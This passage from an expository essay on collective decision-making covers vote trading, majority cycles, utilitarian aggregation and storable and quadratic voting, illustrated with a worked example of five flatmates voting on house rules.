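| All five rules | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |

The win may not last. If Dan proposes dropping the bathroom rule, everyone except Carla votes for the change. If someone then proposes dropping the other two rules as well, Carla, Dan and Ella vote yes, and the flat again has no rules. This is a *cycle*, because a majority prefers three rules to none, two rules to three, and no rules to two.

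A three-rule package wins a majority vote against having no rules whenever *b* exceeds 2, but everyone gains from all five rules only when *b* exceeds 4. Each rule the flat adopts changes the total by *b* − 4, so when *b* is between 2 and 4, a majority can pass a package in which every rule lowers the total. With an odd number of members *n*, a package of a bare majority's rules can win once *b* exceeds (*n* − 1)/2.

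At *b* = 6, everyone prefers all five rules to none, but Anna, Ben and Carla each get 4 from their own three rules and only 2 from all five. They have no reason to include Dan's and Ella's rules, even though doing so would raise the flat's total from 6 to 10. A majority that writes its own package will therefore tend to take extreme positions on its members' issues and leave other issues unchanged.

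### Coalitions of minorities

The economist Anthony Downs described alliances of this kind in 1957, and they became known as *coalitions of minorities*. Miller's paper on separable preferences gives four conditions under which such a coalition can overturn the results of separate votes on two issues. Each member sides with the majority on one issue and the minority on the other. Some members are in the minority on the first issue, and the rest are in the minority on the second. Each member cares more about the issue on which they are in the minority. Together, the members make up more than half of the voters.

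Whether enough such people exist depends on how popular the majority positions are, how closely views on the two issues are related, and what people care about most. Shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the voters hold the majority positions on the two issues, and shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ don't. Miller sorts the voters into four clusters. The number *r* is 0 if views on the two issues are unrelated, and positive if people who side with the majority on one issue tend to do so on the other.

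| | With the majority on issue 2 | In the minority on issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With the majority on issue 1 | *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* | *p*₁*q*₂ − *r* |
| In the minority on issue 1 | *q*₁*p*₂ − *r* | *q*₁*q*₂ + *r* |

Now compare the package of both majority positions with the package of both minority positions. Voters in the top left cell always prefer the first and voters in the bottom right cell always prefer the second. Everyone else has to decide which issue matters more. If *F* is the fraction of these mixed voters who care more about the issue on which they are in the minority, the minority package wins when

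*q*₁*q*₂ + *r* + *F*(*p*₁*q*₂ + *q*₁*p*₂ − 2*r*) > ½

If both majority positions have 60% support and views on the two issues are unrelated, *F* has to exceed about 71%. At *r* = 0.1 it has to exceed 86%, and from *r* = 0.14 upwards the coalition can't win, because at least half of the voters hold both majority positions. At the minimum, *r* = −0.16, nobody is in the minority on both issues and *F* only has to exceed 62.5%. The popularity of the majority positions matters just as much. If both have 75% support and views are unrelated, 56% of voters hold both, so the coalition can't win.

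The majority positions can be defeated only if *F* is above one half, so they survive if mixed voters are as likely to care about the issue they win as about the one they lose. Single-issue members like the flatmates are unusual because each is in the minority on the issue they care about most, so *F* is 1 once *b* is high enough.

Even so, no two-rule package can beat having no rules in the flat, however large *b* is, because three people oppose both rules. Adding a third rule leaves only Dan and Ella opposed to everything. Miller notes that adding issues has two opposite effects, since it puts more people in the minority on something but makes each of them accept more losses for one win. If a population is divided into twenty groups of 5%, each with its own cause, a majority package has to include eleven of the causes, and each member's own cause has to matter more to them than avoiding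 the other ten. If most people resemble Finn, the sixth flatmate, who mildly dislikes every rule, no package can win a straight majority vote against the status quo.

### How trading is linked to cycles

The cycle in the flat follows from a theorem in *On division of the question* (Kadane 1972). The theorem applies when preferences are separable and each issue has a position that beats every other in a majority vote. If some package beats all other packages, it is the one that separate votes would produce. If no package does, the result of the separate votes belongs to a cycle whose members beat everything outside it.

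Removing one rule at a time from Anna, Ben and Carla's package shows why. The flatmates prefer two of the rules to three, one to two, and none to one, each by four votes to one, because four of the five oppose each rule whether or not the others pass. Any package can be changed into the result of separate votes in the same way, one issue at a time, with a majority preferring each change. So if a majority prefers some package to that result, the majority preferences form a cycle.

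Peter Bernholz, Thomas Schwartz and others reached similar results in the 1970s but disagreed about what the results applied to. Miller (1977), in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, traced much of the disagreement to two activities that people had treated as one. He uses "logrolling" for a majority combining to impose an outcome that all its members prefer. With separable preferences and yes-or-no issues, this is possible exactly when the result of the separate votes is part of a cycle. He uses "vote trading" for a few members swapping votes while everyone else votes as before. This can happen without a cycle.

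Suppose five people vote on two issues, and each majority position wins by three votes to two. One voter is in the majority on the first issue but cares more about the second, and another is in the opposite situation. If both vote against their own side on the issue they care less about, both results flip. The two traders gain, but the other three lose, so a majority would prefer the original outcome, which may well be the best possible one by majority standards. *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading* (Schwartz, 1977) argues that an outcome no winning coalition wants to replace must be the one chosen without trading, but that trading can produce a very different outcome.

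In the flat, two people gain nothing by trading votes, because two yes votes cannot pass a rule. At least three members have to promise each other support.

Kadane shows that a chair can break the cycle by automatically dividing every amendment, so that members vote on each change separately. The combination of majority positions then defeats all amendments. But separate votes can also leave everyone worse off. In his example, each of three proposals taxes one voter a dollar and gives thirty cents to each of the other two. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and everyone ends up forty cents poorer. Preventing this loss requires voting on the proposals as a package.

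Packages can unite opponents as well as supporters. Kadane looked at nine American states that put constitutional revisions to the voters between 1967 and 1969. Five states submitted theirs as a single package, and the voters rejected all five. The other four divided theirs into 37 parts, of which 35 passed. He argued that most voters favored modernization but a few strongly objected to each particular change, so a single package brought together objectors whom separate questions would have kept apart. The states may have differed in other ways too, since nobody assigned them to one method or the other.

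### Whether trading makes people better off

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) give the classic defense of vote trading in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. If someone who strongly opposes a measure can get a mild supporter to vote against it in return for a vote on another issue, both gain. Trading changes the result only when the minority cares more than the majority, because a majority that cares as much can match any offer.

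Their example is a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might pass in a national referendum with 51% support, little of it intense. In Congress it would fail, because the threatened minority's representatives would offer their votes on other measures in exchange for votes against it. So intense minorities can trade votes to protect the status quo as well as to pass measures they want.

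But the same chapter contains one of the best-known arguments against trading, which Tullock first published in 1959. A hundred farmers share a network of local roads, with four or five farmers depending on each road. All hundred pay for every repair. If they vote on each road separately and consider only their own interests, no road gets repaired. If they trade, each farmer makes deals with about fifty others, enough for a majority. He compares the benefit of repairing his own road with the taxes for the roads he has promised to support. But the other farmers make deals too, so he also pays for roads he voted against. The roads end up better maintained than the farmers along them would find worth the cost.

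The same thing can happen in the flat. If the five sit around a table at *b* = 3 and each swaps votes with both neighbors, every rule has three supporters and all five pass. Anna gains 3 from silence and loses 2 from the rules that Ben and Ella wanted, so her own trades leave her 1 ahead. But Carla and Dan have also traded votes, and their rules cost her another 2. Everybody ends up with −1. This differs from the three-member package because nobody is left out and the decision is extreme on every issue. At *b* = 6 the same swaps would leave everybody with 2, so whether this kind of trading does harm depends on how intense the preferences are.

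Riker and Brams constructed a purer case, with three legislators and six proposals. The numbers show what each legislator gains or loses if a proposal passes:

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Legislator 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Legislator 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, all six proposals pass by two votes to one and each legislator gains 2. But if legislator 2 gives legislator 3 a vote on X in return for a vote on Y, both proposals fail. Each trader gives up a benefit of 2 to avoid a loss of 4, a net gain of 2, while legislator 1 loses 6. Legislators 1 and 2 then make a similar trade on W and Z, and legislators 1 and 3 make one on T and V. After the three trades, all six proposals have failed. Each legislator has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, and so ends with 0 instead of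 2.

Uslaner and Davis (1975) found that the paradox can occur under a unanimity rule too.

Casella and Macé (2020) review this literature in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and conclude that trading votes for votes is typically inefficient, and that it can be shown to improve on no trading only under strong assumptions. Trades affect people who take no part in them, and there is no general reason why these effects should balance out.

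Mutually beneficial trades between two people must eventually stop, because each person gives up a decisive vote on an issue they care less about for one on an issue they care more about. Larger groups can trade in endless loops, but Casella and Macé report a proof that at least one sequence of trades always reaches a stopping point, and that its outcome is Pareto efficient if groups of any size may trade. In Riker and Brams's example, all three legislators would gladly agree to undo their trades. Even when one outcome would beat all others in majority votes, trading need not stop there, contrary to Tullock's claim.

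Experiments give the theory partial support. In a laboratory study by Casella and Thomas Palfrey, more than two-thirds of the final vote allocations were stable, meaning that no group could gain from another trade. On average, the participants who the theory predicted would end up with extra votes on a proposal did. But many trades involved votes that couldn't affect the outcome. Participants collected votes on the proposals they cared about most, perhaps as insurance, and the theory doesn't allow for this behavior.

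Trading also requires people to keep their promises. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which people voted on proposals one after another and could see how everyone had voted. Participants often helped to pass someone else's proposal in the hope of a return favor, but early proposals passed more often than later ones, so people whose turn came last were less likely to be repaid. Promises are more likely to hold in groups that meet repeatedly. If the flatmates at *b* = 6 expect to keep voting on rules, each can support the others' causes today because anyone who breaks the deal will lose their own rule next time.

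### Letting one person write the packages

Casella and Macé also describe work by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which an outsider, rather than the members, decides what goes into each bill. Suppose three voters have one cause each, and each gains 3 if their own passes and loses 2 for each of the others that passes. Every cause fails if voted on separately, and a bundle of all three fails unanimously because everyone would lose 1. But the outsider can split each cause in half and write a bill for each pair of causes, combining half of one with half of the other. Each bill benefits two voters by ½ and passes. Together, the three bills enact all three causes in full, so everyone loses 1.

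The same trick works in the flat if a third of a rule brings a third of its gains and losses. Someone who wants a strict household could write five bills, each containing a third of the rules of three neighboring members. When *b* = 3, each bill would pass by three votes to two, and together they would enact the full set of rules, which nobody wants.

Voting on a bundle of issues can go wrong even when no voter is single-issue. Jones and colleagues simulated groups that accept or reject a whole bundle of randomly generated issues and found that the vote was slightly beneficial on average. A schemer with full information can do far more damage. They give an example with seven voters and nine issues in which every voter rejects the bundle, although seven of the issues have majority support. Each voter likes four issues and dislikes five, and each of the seven majority-supported issues has four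 supporters.

### How far majorities can wander

A chair who controls only the order of votes can also get the flat to adopt all five rules at *b* = 3. Starting with no rules, the members first adopt Anna's, Ben's and Carla's by three votes to two. They then drop Carla's by four to one. Finally, the chair puts all five rules to a vote against the remaining two. Carla, Dan and Ella vote for all five because they prefer −1 to −2. If the chair ends the meeting there, the outcome is extreme on every issue, and all five members would rather have kept the status quo.

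In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result for issues on which positions vary by degree. If members judge outcomes by their distance from an ideal point on two or more such issues, usually no position beats all others by majority vote. In that case, some series of majority votes leads from any position to any other, even one far beyond what any member wants.

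Settling one graded issue at a time prevents this, because it leads to the median on each issue. But Feld and Grofman point out that someone has to decide what counts as an issue, and they study how easily people can manipulate the result through that choice. If the flatmates at *w* = 3 voted on a single scale of general strictness that moved all five rules together, they would all choose about 4.3 instead of the 0 that separate votes give.

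William Riker concluded from results like McKelvey's that the outcomes of democratic voting are arbitrary. Mackie describes this view as influential among English-speaking political scientists, though many social choice theorists don't share it. Miller draws almost the opposite political lesson from cycles, arguing that if any winning package can be defeated, the losers have a reason to keep taking part and look for a better coalition later.

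There are also reasons to expect majority decisions to stray less far from the center than McKelvey's theorem allows. The chair's scheme works only if members vote for the option they prefer at each step without considering where the next vote will lead. When voters look ahead through a known series of votes, or when two candidates compete for a majority, the result tends to fall in the *uncovered set*, which contains the outcomes that no other outcome covers. Outcome A *covers* outcome B if A beats B and also beats every outcome that B beats.

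At *b* = 3, having no rules covers having all five. The full set beats only the ten two-rule packages, and having no rules beats all of those too. Voters who look ahead therefore wouldn't end up with all five rules. At *b* = 6, the full set covers having no rules. But the three-rule packages are uncovered at both values, so looking ahead doesn't stop a majority from imposing its own causes.

For graded positions, the size of the uncovered set depends on the *yolk*. With two issues, a *median line* is any line with no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. McKelvey showed in 1986 that the uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's center. In large groups whose opinions are spread fairly evenly around a center, the yolk is usually small, so outcomes should fall near that center.

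The flat is small, and its members' preferences are unevenly spread. If the members cared equally about all five issues, the yolk (now a five-dimensional ball) would have its center at 2 on every scale and a radius of about 3.7. Five full-strength rules would lie outside McKelvey's limit, but three would fall just inside it. The limit also assumes that everyone measures distance in the same way, whereas each single-issue member puts extra weight on a different scale.

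Requiring more than a bare majority can also stop the wandering. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favorite position. In a group of five, 64% means four votes. When *b* = 3, a four-vote requirement would keep the flat at the status quo, since no package makes four people better off.

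### Parties and intense groups

Most voters never trade votes, but parties can do it for them through what Buchanan and Tullock call implicit logrolling. A party combines policies, knowing that some people care so much about one of them that they will vote for the party even if they dislike all the rest. In this way, the party builds a coalition of minorities.

Kathleen Bawn, Martin Cohen and colleagues developed this idea in *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012). They argue that American parties are alliances of interest groups and activists with intense demands on particular issues. The groups agree on candidates who will support the whole alliance's program, and they do much of their work in nominations, where most voters pay little attention. This inattention lets the alliance depart from what the public wants, but only to a limited extent, because its candidates still have to win elections.

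This helps explain how small groups can succeed even when most voters are like Finn, who would vote against any package of strict rules if he read it. If he doesn't notice the noise rule, or doesn't think it's worth changing his vote over, the groups no longer need to combine enough causes to form a majority by themselves.

In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), Seth Hill argues that intense minorities can win even when voters notice and candidates care only about winning. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters oppose a rule and 40 support it, but only a tenth of the opponents would change their vote over it, compared with half of the supporters. A candidate who opposes the rule can hope to attract 6 voters on that issue, while one who supports it can hope to attract 20. The minority doesn't need allies or vote trades, but it has to convince candidates that it cares, which its members can do by giving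 up time or money for their cause.

A candidate could repeat the calculation on several issues and promise every intense group its strict rule. The opponents' mild losses would then add up. Finn might ignore a loss of 1 from one rule, but he would have more reason to vote against a candidate whose full program gave him a loss of 5.

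## Adding up strengths of preference

A group that wants intensity to count can score every outcome for each member, add up the scores and choose the outcome with the highest total. This total is called the *utilitarian sum*. In the flat, adopting each strict rule changes the sum by *b* − 4, so the group would adopt none of them at *b* = 3 and all five at *b* = 6.

Adding up preferences avoids the unanimous regret that separate votes cause at *b* = 6 and rules out the three-rule package that a majority can force through at *b* = 3. Bundling makes no difference, because a rule that lowers the total alone also lowers it in a package. If members differ in intensity, the flat adopts only the rules whose supporters have a *b* above 4, so the decision can also be extreme on some issues and not on others.

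A higher total doesn't mean that everyone gains. Once Finn, who mildly dislikes every rule, moves in, each rule changes the total by *b* − 5, so all five still pass at *b* = 6. The original flatmates gain 2 each, but Finn loses 5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops methods that maximize the sum while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the flatmates capped each person's loss at 3, they would adopt only three of the rules.

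When strengths of preference are added up, a small group needs very strong preferences to outweigh everyone else. If 5% of people want a rule and everyone else loses one unit from it, the supporters have to gain more than 19 units each, on average, for the rule to win.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum. It relies on choices between gambles, which can also be used to measure *b*. Suppose Anna can keep the status quo or accept a gamble that brings either her own rule or one unwanted rule. At *b* = 6 she accepts if the chance of getting her own rule is above one in seven, and at *b* = 3 she accepts if that chance is above one in four.

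Harsanyi assumed that each member ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed that the group does the same and that it respects unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, the group must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if at least one member prefers it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why these assumptions lead to addition. Their argument could be applied to the flat if the flatmates were considering earplugs for Anna and a frying pan for Ben, neither of which would affect anyone else. They could toss a coin to decide between buying both and buying neither, or to decide which one to buy. Either way, Anna has an even chance of earplugs and Ben has an even chance of a pan, so nobody prefers one toss to the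 other and the group must rank them equally. If buying nothing scores 0, half the group's score for both purchases equals half its score for the earplugs plus half its score for the pan. The score for both is therefore the sum of the scores for each.

Only Anna cares about the earplugs, so the group's score for them must be her score multiplied by some weight. The full result, as stated by Karni and Weymark (2024) in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, is that the group's score is a weighted sum of the members' scores, with positive weights, plus a constant. The weights are unique if, for each member, there is a pair of gambles between which only that member has a preference. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, but later authors have proved the theorem in other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*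 (2025) shows that the conclusion also holds approximately when a group nearly respects unanimity.

The theorem doesn't require equal weights, and the choice of weights can change the decision. At *b* = 6, if Anna's gains and losses count more than three times as much as anyone else's, the flat adopts only the silence rule, because each of the other four lowers the weighted total.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that scores derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a score equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total score than one with 10 and one with none, although the total well-being is the same. A group that adds such scores gives priority to people who are worse off, so it isn't following utilitarianism.

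Others reject one of the premises. Peter Diamond, also an economist, argued in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer a coin toss between two people's wishes to granting one of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance. But under expected utility theory, if adopting Anna's rule and adopting Ben's are equally good for the group, a coin toss between them is no better than either.

### Compromise, or all or nothing

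In the graded version, the members' combined loss on one scale is

*w*(10 − *x*)² + 4*x*²

where *x* is the group's position. Moving up slightly from *x* reduces the supporter's loss at a rate of 2*w*(10 − *x*) and increases the other four members' combined loss at a rate of 8*x*. The best position is where the two rates are equal, at *x* = 10*w*/(*w* + 4), which is also the common level that suits every flatmate best.

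This is a weighted average of the members' ideal points, in which one person at 10 counts *w* times and four people at 0 count once each. Greater intensity moves the result closer to 10, but never all the way. At *w* = 36, the result is 9.

If loss is proportional to distance, each step up the scale reduces the supporter's loss by *w* and increases the others' combined loss by 4. Every step has the same net effect, so total loss is lowest at 0 when *w* is below 4 and at 10 when *w* is above 4.

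Squared losses produce compromise because the first steps away from 0 help the supporter most and hurt the others least. This may describe Anna well, since she would sleep better with even a few quiet hours. But if Ben gets no benefit from a partial ban on meat, adding up preferences leads to either a full ban or no ban, even if the others' losses are squared. So members with intense preferences and the same ideal points can end up with moderate or strict rules, depending on how much they value getting part of what they want.

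### Comparing one person's strength with another's

Suppose *b* = 3 for everyone, but Anna doubles all her scores, so that silence is worth 6 to her and each unwanted rule costs her 2. Her rule now raises the total by 2 and passes. Doubling her scores doesn't change any choice she makes between outcomes or gambles, so we can't tell from her choices whether she feels everything twice as strongly or just uses bigger numbers.

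A common remedy is *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales each person's scores so that their best outcome is worth 1 and their worst 0. Anna's doubling then has no effect. According to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), rescaling prevents people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high scores.

But rescaling also changes who wins when everyone is honest. Finn's scores run only from 0 to −5, while a flatmate with *b* = 6 has scores from 6 down to −4. Putting both on the same range doubles Finn's influence relative to the flatmate's. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes two ways to standardize the weights that a person puts on different considerations. The weights can add up to 1, or the sum of their squares can equal 1. Both describe the same ranking for one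 person, but they can lead to different decisions when a group adds up its members' weights:

| How the six members' scores are scaled | All five rules pass if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|
| No rescaling | 5 |
| Same range, or same total weight | 6 |
| Same sum of squared weights | about 7.4 |

Giving everyone the same range of scores and giving everyone the same total produce the same result here, because the flat can adopt any combination of rules. When a group must choose one option from a short list, however, a fixed total favors people who care about only one thing. Suppose the five flatmates can afford only one of a sofa, a bike rack or some plants. Two want only the sofa. The other three like the rack and the plants equally and don't want the sofa. If everyone's scores run from 0 to 1, the sofa gets 2 points and the others get 3 each. If everyone's scores must add up to 1, the sofa still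 gets 2, but the rack and the plants get 1.5 each, so the sofa wins.

Relative utilitarianism is also sensitive to proposals that nobody wants, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) explains. Suppose *b* = 6 and somebody proposes letting a band rehearse in the living room, which would lower Anna's utility by 20 and everyone else's by 1. The proposal has no chance of passing, but it widens Anna's range from 10 to 30, so her rule is now worth 0.2 on the common scale. The other four members' ranges grow from 10 to 11, and their combined loss from silence is about 0.36. The flatmates therefore reject Anna's rule and adopt the other four.

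Karni and Weymark defend a common range as a moral assumption, treating everyone as having the same capacity for well-being whether or not they do. If two members have opposite preferences of equal strength on this scale and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. This is a reasonable way to give everyone an equal say, but it gives no extra weight to someone who really does suffer more.

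Strengths of preference are also hard to add up when people refuse to make trade-offs. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers one person who would categorically prohibit excessive pollution and another who would categorically protect the freedom to drive however one likes. Measuring these views might give infinite strength on both sides, which leaves no meaningful total. The group could cap the strength of everyone's preferences, but that misrepresents what these people believe.

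### Exaggeration

If members report their own scores, each has a reason to exaggerate. At *b* = 3, Anna can get her rule passed by claiming that it is worth 5 to her. If all five do this, the flat adopts every rule and everyone ends up with −1. If they had all been honest, the flat would have adopted no rules and everyone would have been better off.

Rescaling doesn't prevent this, because members can still misstate how much they care about one issue compared with another. Anna can put all her weight on silence and claim not to mind the other rules. If everyone does the same, no rule has any declared opponents and all five pass. Groups can discourage exaggeration by giving members a limited number of votes, so that exaggerating on one issue leaves fewer votes for the others. They can also try to infer how strongly members care from the choices they make.

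*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a method of the second kind. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people said which of two outcomes they preferred when a self-driving car couldn't avoid a fatal crash. Other researchers proposed using these answers to estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature of a case, then averaging the weights to guide the car's decisions.

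Feffer and colleagues modeled the population as a majority and a minority, and assumed that everyone in a group shares the same weights. They treated each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length, so only its direction matters. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree about randomly chosen cases. At a right angle, they disagree about half the cases.

Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes. By their formulas, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the two arrows are at a right angle, but only about 13% if the angle is 150 degrees. When the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, averaging mostly shortens the majority's arrow and hardly turns it.

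Strategic reporting makes things worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way until the average points exactly where the majority wants. So the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report. With a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists unless the angle is about 155 degrees or more.

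The model has only two groups, each with identical members, whereas the flatmates disagree in five different directions. But it shows that averaging strengths of preference can still give a majority complete control.

Feffer and colleagues also considered taking the median of each weight separately, which is strategy-proof but lets the majority win every dispute even if everyone is honest. *Random dictatorship* instead follows the wishes of one person chosen by lot. People do best by being honest, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. In the flat, this method would produce one strict rule chosen at random. Before the draw, each flatmate's expected result would be (*b* − 4)/5, which is 0.4 at *b* = 6, compared with 2 from adopting all five rules. Critics have also complained that the method leaves too much to chance.

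### Whether intensity should count

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares much more than the majority. He doubted that a constitutional rule could solve this problem. Equal representation of the states in the US Senate, for example, protects people in small states whether or not they feel strongly about an issue.

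The case for counting intensity is strongest when a decision harms a few people a lot and benefits many people slightly. Suppose a plastic ban would benefit three flatmates by 1 each and harm Anna by 6 because of her medical supplies. A majority would pass the ban, but adding up the benefits and harms gives −3, so it would be rejected under that method. Treating people equally arguably means giving equal concern to what happens to each of them, and the ban hurts Anna far more than it helps anyone else.

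Kendall and Carey took up Dahl's problem in the article with the tired Mr. Smith and his three friends. The friends can see that he cares more than they do without adding anything up, and they give up little by letting him sit and chat. But this depends on people knowing each other and wanting to stay on good terms. Strangers voting in a referendum can't tell whether others feel as strongly as they claim.

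Defenders of one person, one vote reply that a group shouldn't give people more power for having stronger feelings. If strengths of preference are added up, an easygoing person like Finn can lose every time to someone who becomes furious about small things. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. A vocal minority taught it to be vulgar by interacting with it repeatedly. Baum thinks that giving everyone an equal say might have worked better, but he warns that strictly equal votes can let a majority override minority interests.

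The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting *personal preferences*, about one's own goods and opportunities, but not *external preferences*, about what other people should have. He argued that counting external preferences makes a person's share depend on how much others respect or like them, and so fails to treat everyone as an equal. Suppose *b* = 6 for Ben, with 2 coming from the smell of meat and 4 from his wish that the others wouldn't eat it. If the group counts only the 2 and subtracts the others' loss of 4, his rule changes the total by 2 − 4 = −2 and fails. The two parts are hard to separate in practice, though, and the principle would also exclude generous wishes for other people.

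Another worry is that a few fanatics could control the outcome. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes the sum as biased towards the strong opinions of small groups. If *b* were 1,000 for Ben, his rule would pass despite the mild objections of 999 people. A supporter of the sum can answer that if Ben would really suffer that much, the others should put up with a small inconvenience. This answer is convincing when the number measures suffering, but less so when it measures how strongly he wants to control what other people do.

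The most basic objection is that positions on moral questions are judgments, not preferences. Jurors who think a defendant is guilty don't get a conviction by feeling more strongly than the rest. On this view, Ben's intensity shows how sure he is that eating meat is wrong, which isn't evidence that he is right. Many people with strong moral convictions would agree that their cause should win because it is right, regardless of how much anyone wants it.

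Confidence is sometimes a sign of knowledge, but a group would need to check that it is before giving confident people more weight. Broockman's surveys give little reason to assume that confident people know more, since people who knew more about politics chose extreme policies less often.

So the case for adding up intensities is strong when *b* measures lost sleep or medical needs and much weaker when it measures beliefs about how others should live. The five flatmates' causes include both kinds, although they all have the same *b* in the example.

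### What people choose as a compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people find the sum intuitive by comparing it with the *Nash product*, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. Suppose one health policy saves two groups $101 each per medical visit and a third group $1, while another saves all three groups $51 each. The first has the higher sum, 203 to 153. The second has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201, because a very small gain for anyone greatly lowers the product.

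In one experiment, American adults chose the "best compromise" among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. When one proposal had the highest sum and another had the highest product, participants who saw only the numbers chose the one with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 37. Participants shown charts chose the one with the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 24 to 38. Even participants whose only chart represented the sum visually preferred the proposal with the highest product.

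Asking for a compromise may have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept. Every proposal benefited every group, so the experiment doesn't show what people would choose if someone had to lose. People also found the numbers difficult without charts, choosing the proposal that both methods favored in only 56 of 132 answers.

Unlike the sum, the product doesn't require anyone to compare Anna's units with Ben's, because doubling all of Anna's gains doubles the product for every outcome and leaves the ranking unchanged. The group must still decide what counts as zero. If the flat measures gains from the status quo, the product gives the same result as the sum at both values of *b*, and in the graded version it also gives 10*w*/(*w* + 4). But when Finn moves in, every rule leaves him below zero, so if the product requires everyone to gain, it allows no rules. If the group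 sets zero 10 points below the status quo, the product favors all five rules at *b* = 6, despite Finn's losses.

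## Letting voters spend votes unevenly across issues

Each member gets a fixed budget of votes and chooses how many to spend on each issue. The group still settles each issue separately by counting the votes on each side. The budget discourages exaggeration, since any vote that Anna spends on the silence rule is one she can't spend against the other four rules. With *storable votes*, members move votes between issues one for one. With *quadratic voting*, each further vote on the same issue uses more of the budget than the one before.

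### Storable votes

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, imagine 100 citizens and three proposals. The 55 members of group A want all three to pass, and the 45 members of group B want none to. The table shows how much each person gains from winning, and what those gains add up to:

| Issue | Each A member | Each B member | Group A total | Group B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
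| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Under majority voting, group A wins all three votes, although group B has more at stake on issue 3. Trading votes can't help group B, because group A already wins every vote and has no reason to trade.

Each voter could get a regular vote on each issue and one bonus vote to add to any issue. If they all add it to the issue they care about most, group A wins issue 1 by 110 votes to 45 and issue 2 by 55 to 45, but loses issue 3 by 90 to 55. Adding up the strengths of voters' preferences would give the same result, but bonus votes don't require anyone to report that strength as a number.

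Group A can prevent this if it anticipates the move. By shifting its bonus votes to issue 3, it wins there by 110 to 90 and still wins the other two issues by 55 to 45. Group B would then do best to move its bonus votes unexpectedly to issue 2, which it would win by 90 to 55. Casella and colleagues also show that when people have several bonus votes, everyone may spread them evenly. The minority then loses every issue, and no single member can change this by voting differently. To win one, its members have to concentrate their votes on the same issue.

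Under storable votes, issues come up one after another and voters can save votes for later. When a large electorate votes on all issues at once, a simpler design works about as well: each voter gets one regular vote per issue and a single bonus vote to add to any of them. In a large electorate, each vote has roughly the same tiny chance of deciding an issue however many a person casts, so people who could move all their votes would put them all on one issue. The regular votes keep them involved in the rest.

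Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, give a formula for the benefit when neither side has a built-in advantage. Call a voter's average strength of preference *m*, and the average strength on their most important issue *M*. With *k* issues and a bonus vote worth *θ* regular votes, the expected gain over tossing coins, compared with the gain from majority voting, is

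(*km* + *θM*) / (*m*(*k* + *θ*))

With four issues, a bonus vote worth one regular vote, and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, *m* is 0.5 and *M* is 0.8. The ratio is 1.12, a 12% improvement.

### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, *v* votes on an issue cost *v*², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The original version lets people buy votes with money. Suppose winning is worth *u* to a voter and each additional vote raises her chance of winning by *p*, so each additional vote is worth *pu* to her. Once she has *v* votes, buying slightly more costs 2*v* per vote, so she stops when 2*v* = *pu*, or *v* = *pu*/2. If *p* is the same for everybody, a person who cares six times as much buys six times as many votes, and the side with the greater total strength of preference wins.

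Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, note that only a quadratic price leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If *v* votes cost *v*³, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many. Casella and Macé report a more general result by Jon Eguia and Dimitrios Xefteris, which implies that a steeper price brings the outcome closer to one person, one vote, while a flatter one gives more weight to the strongest feelings.

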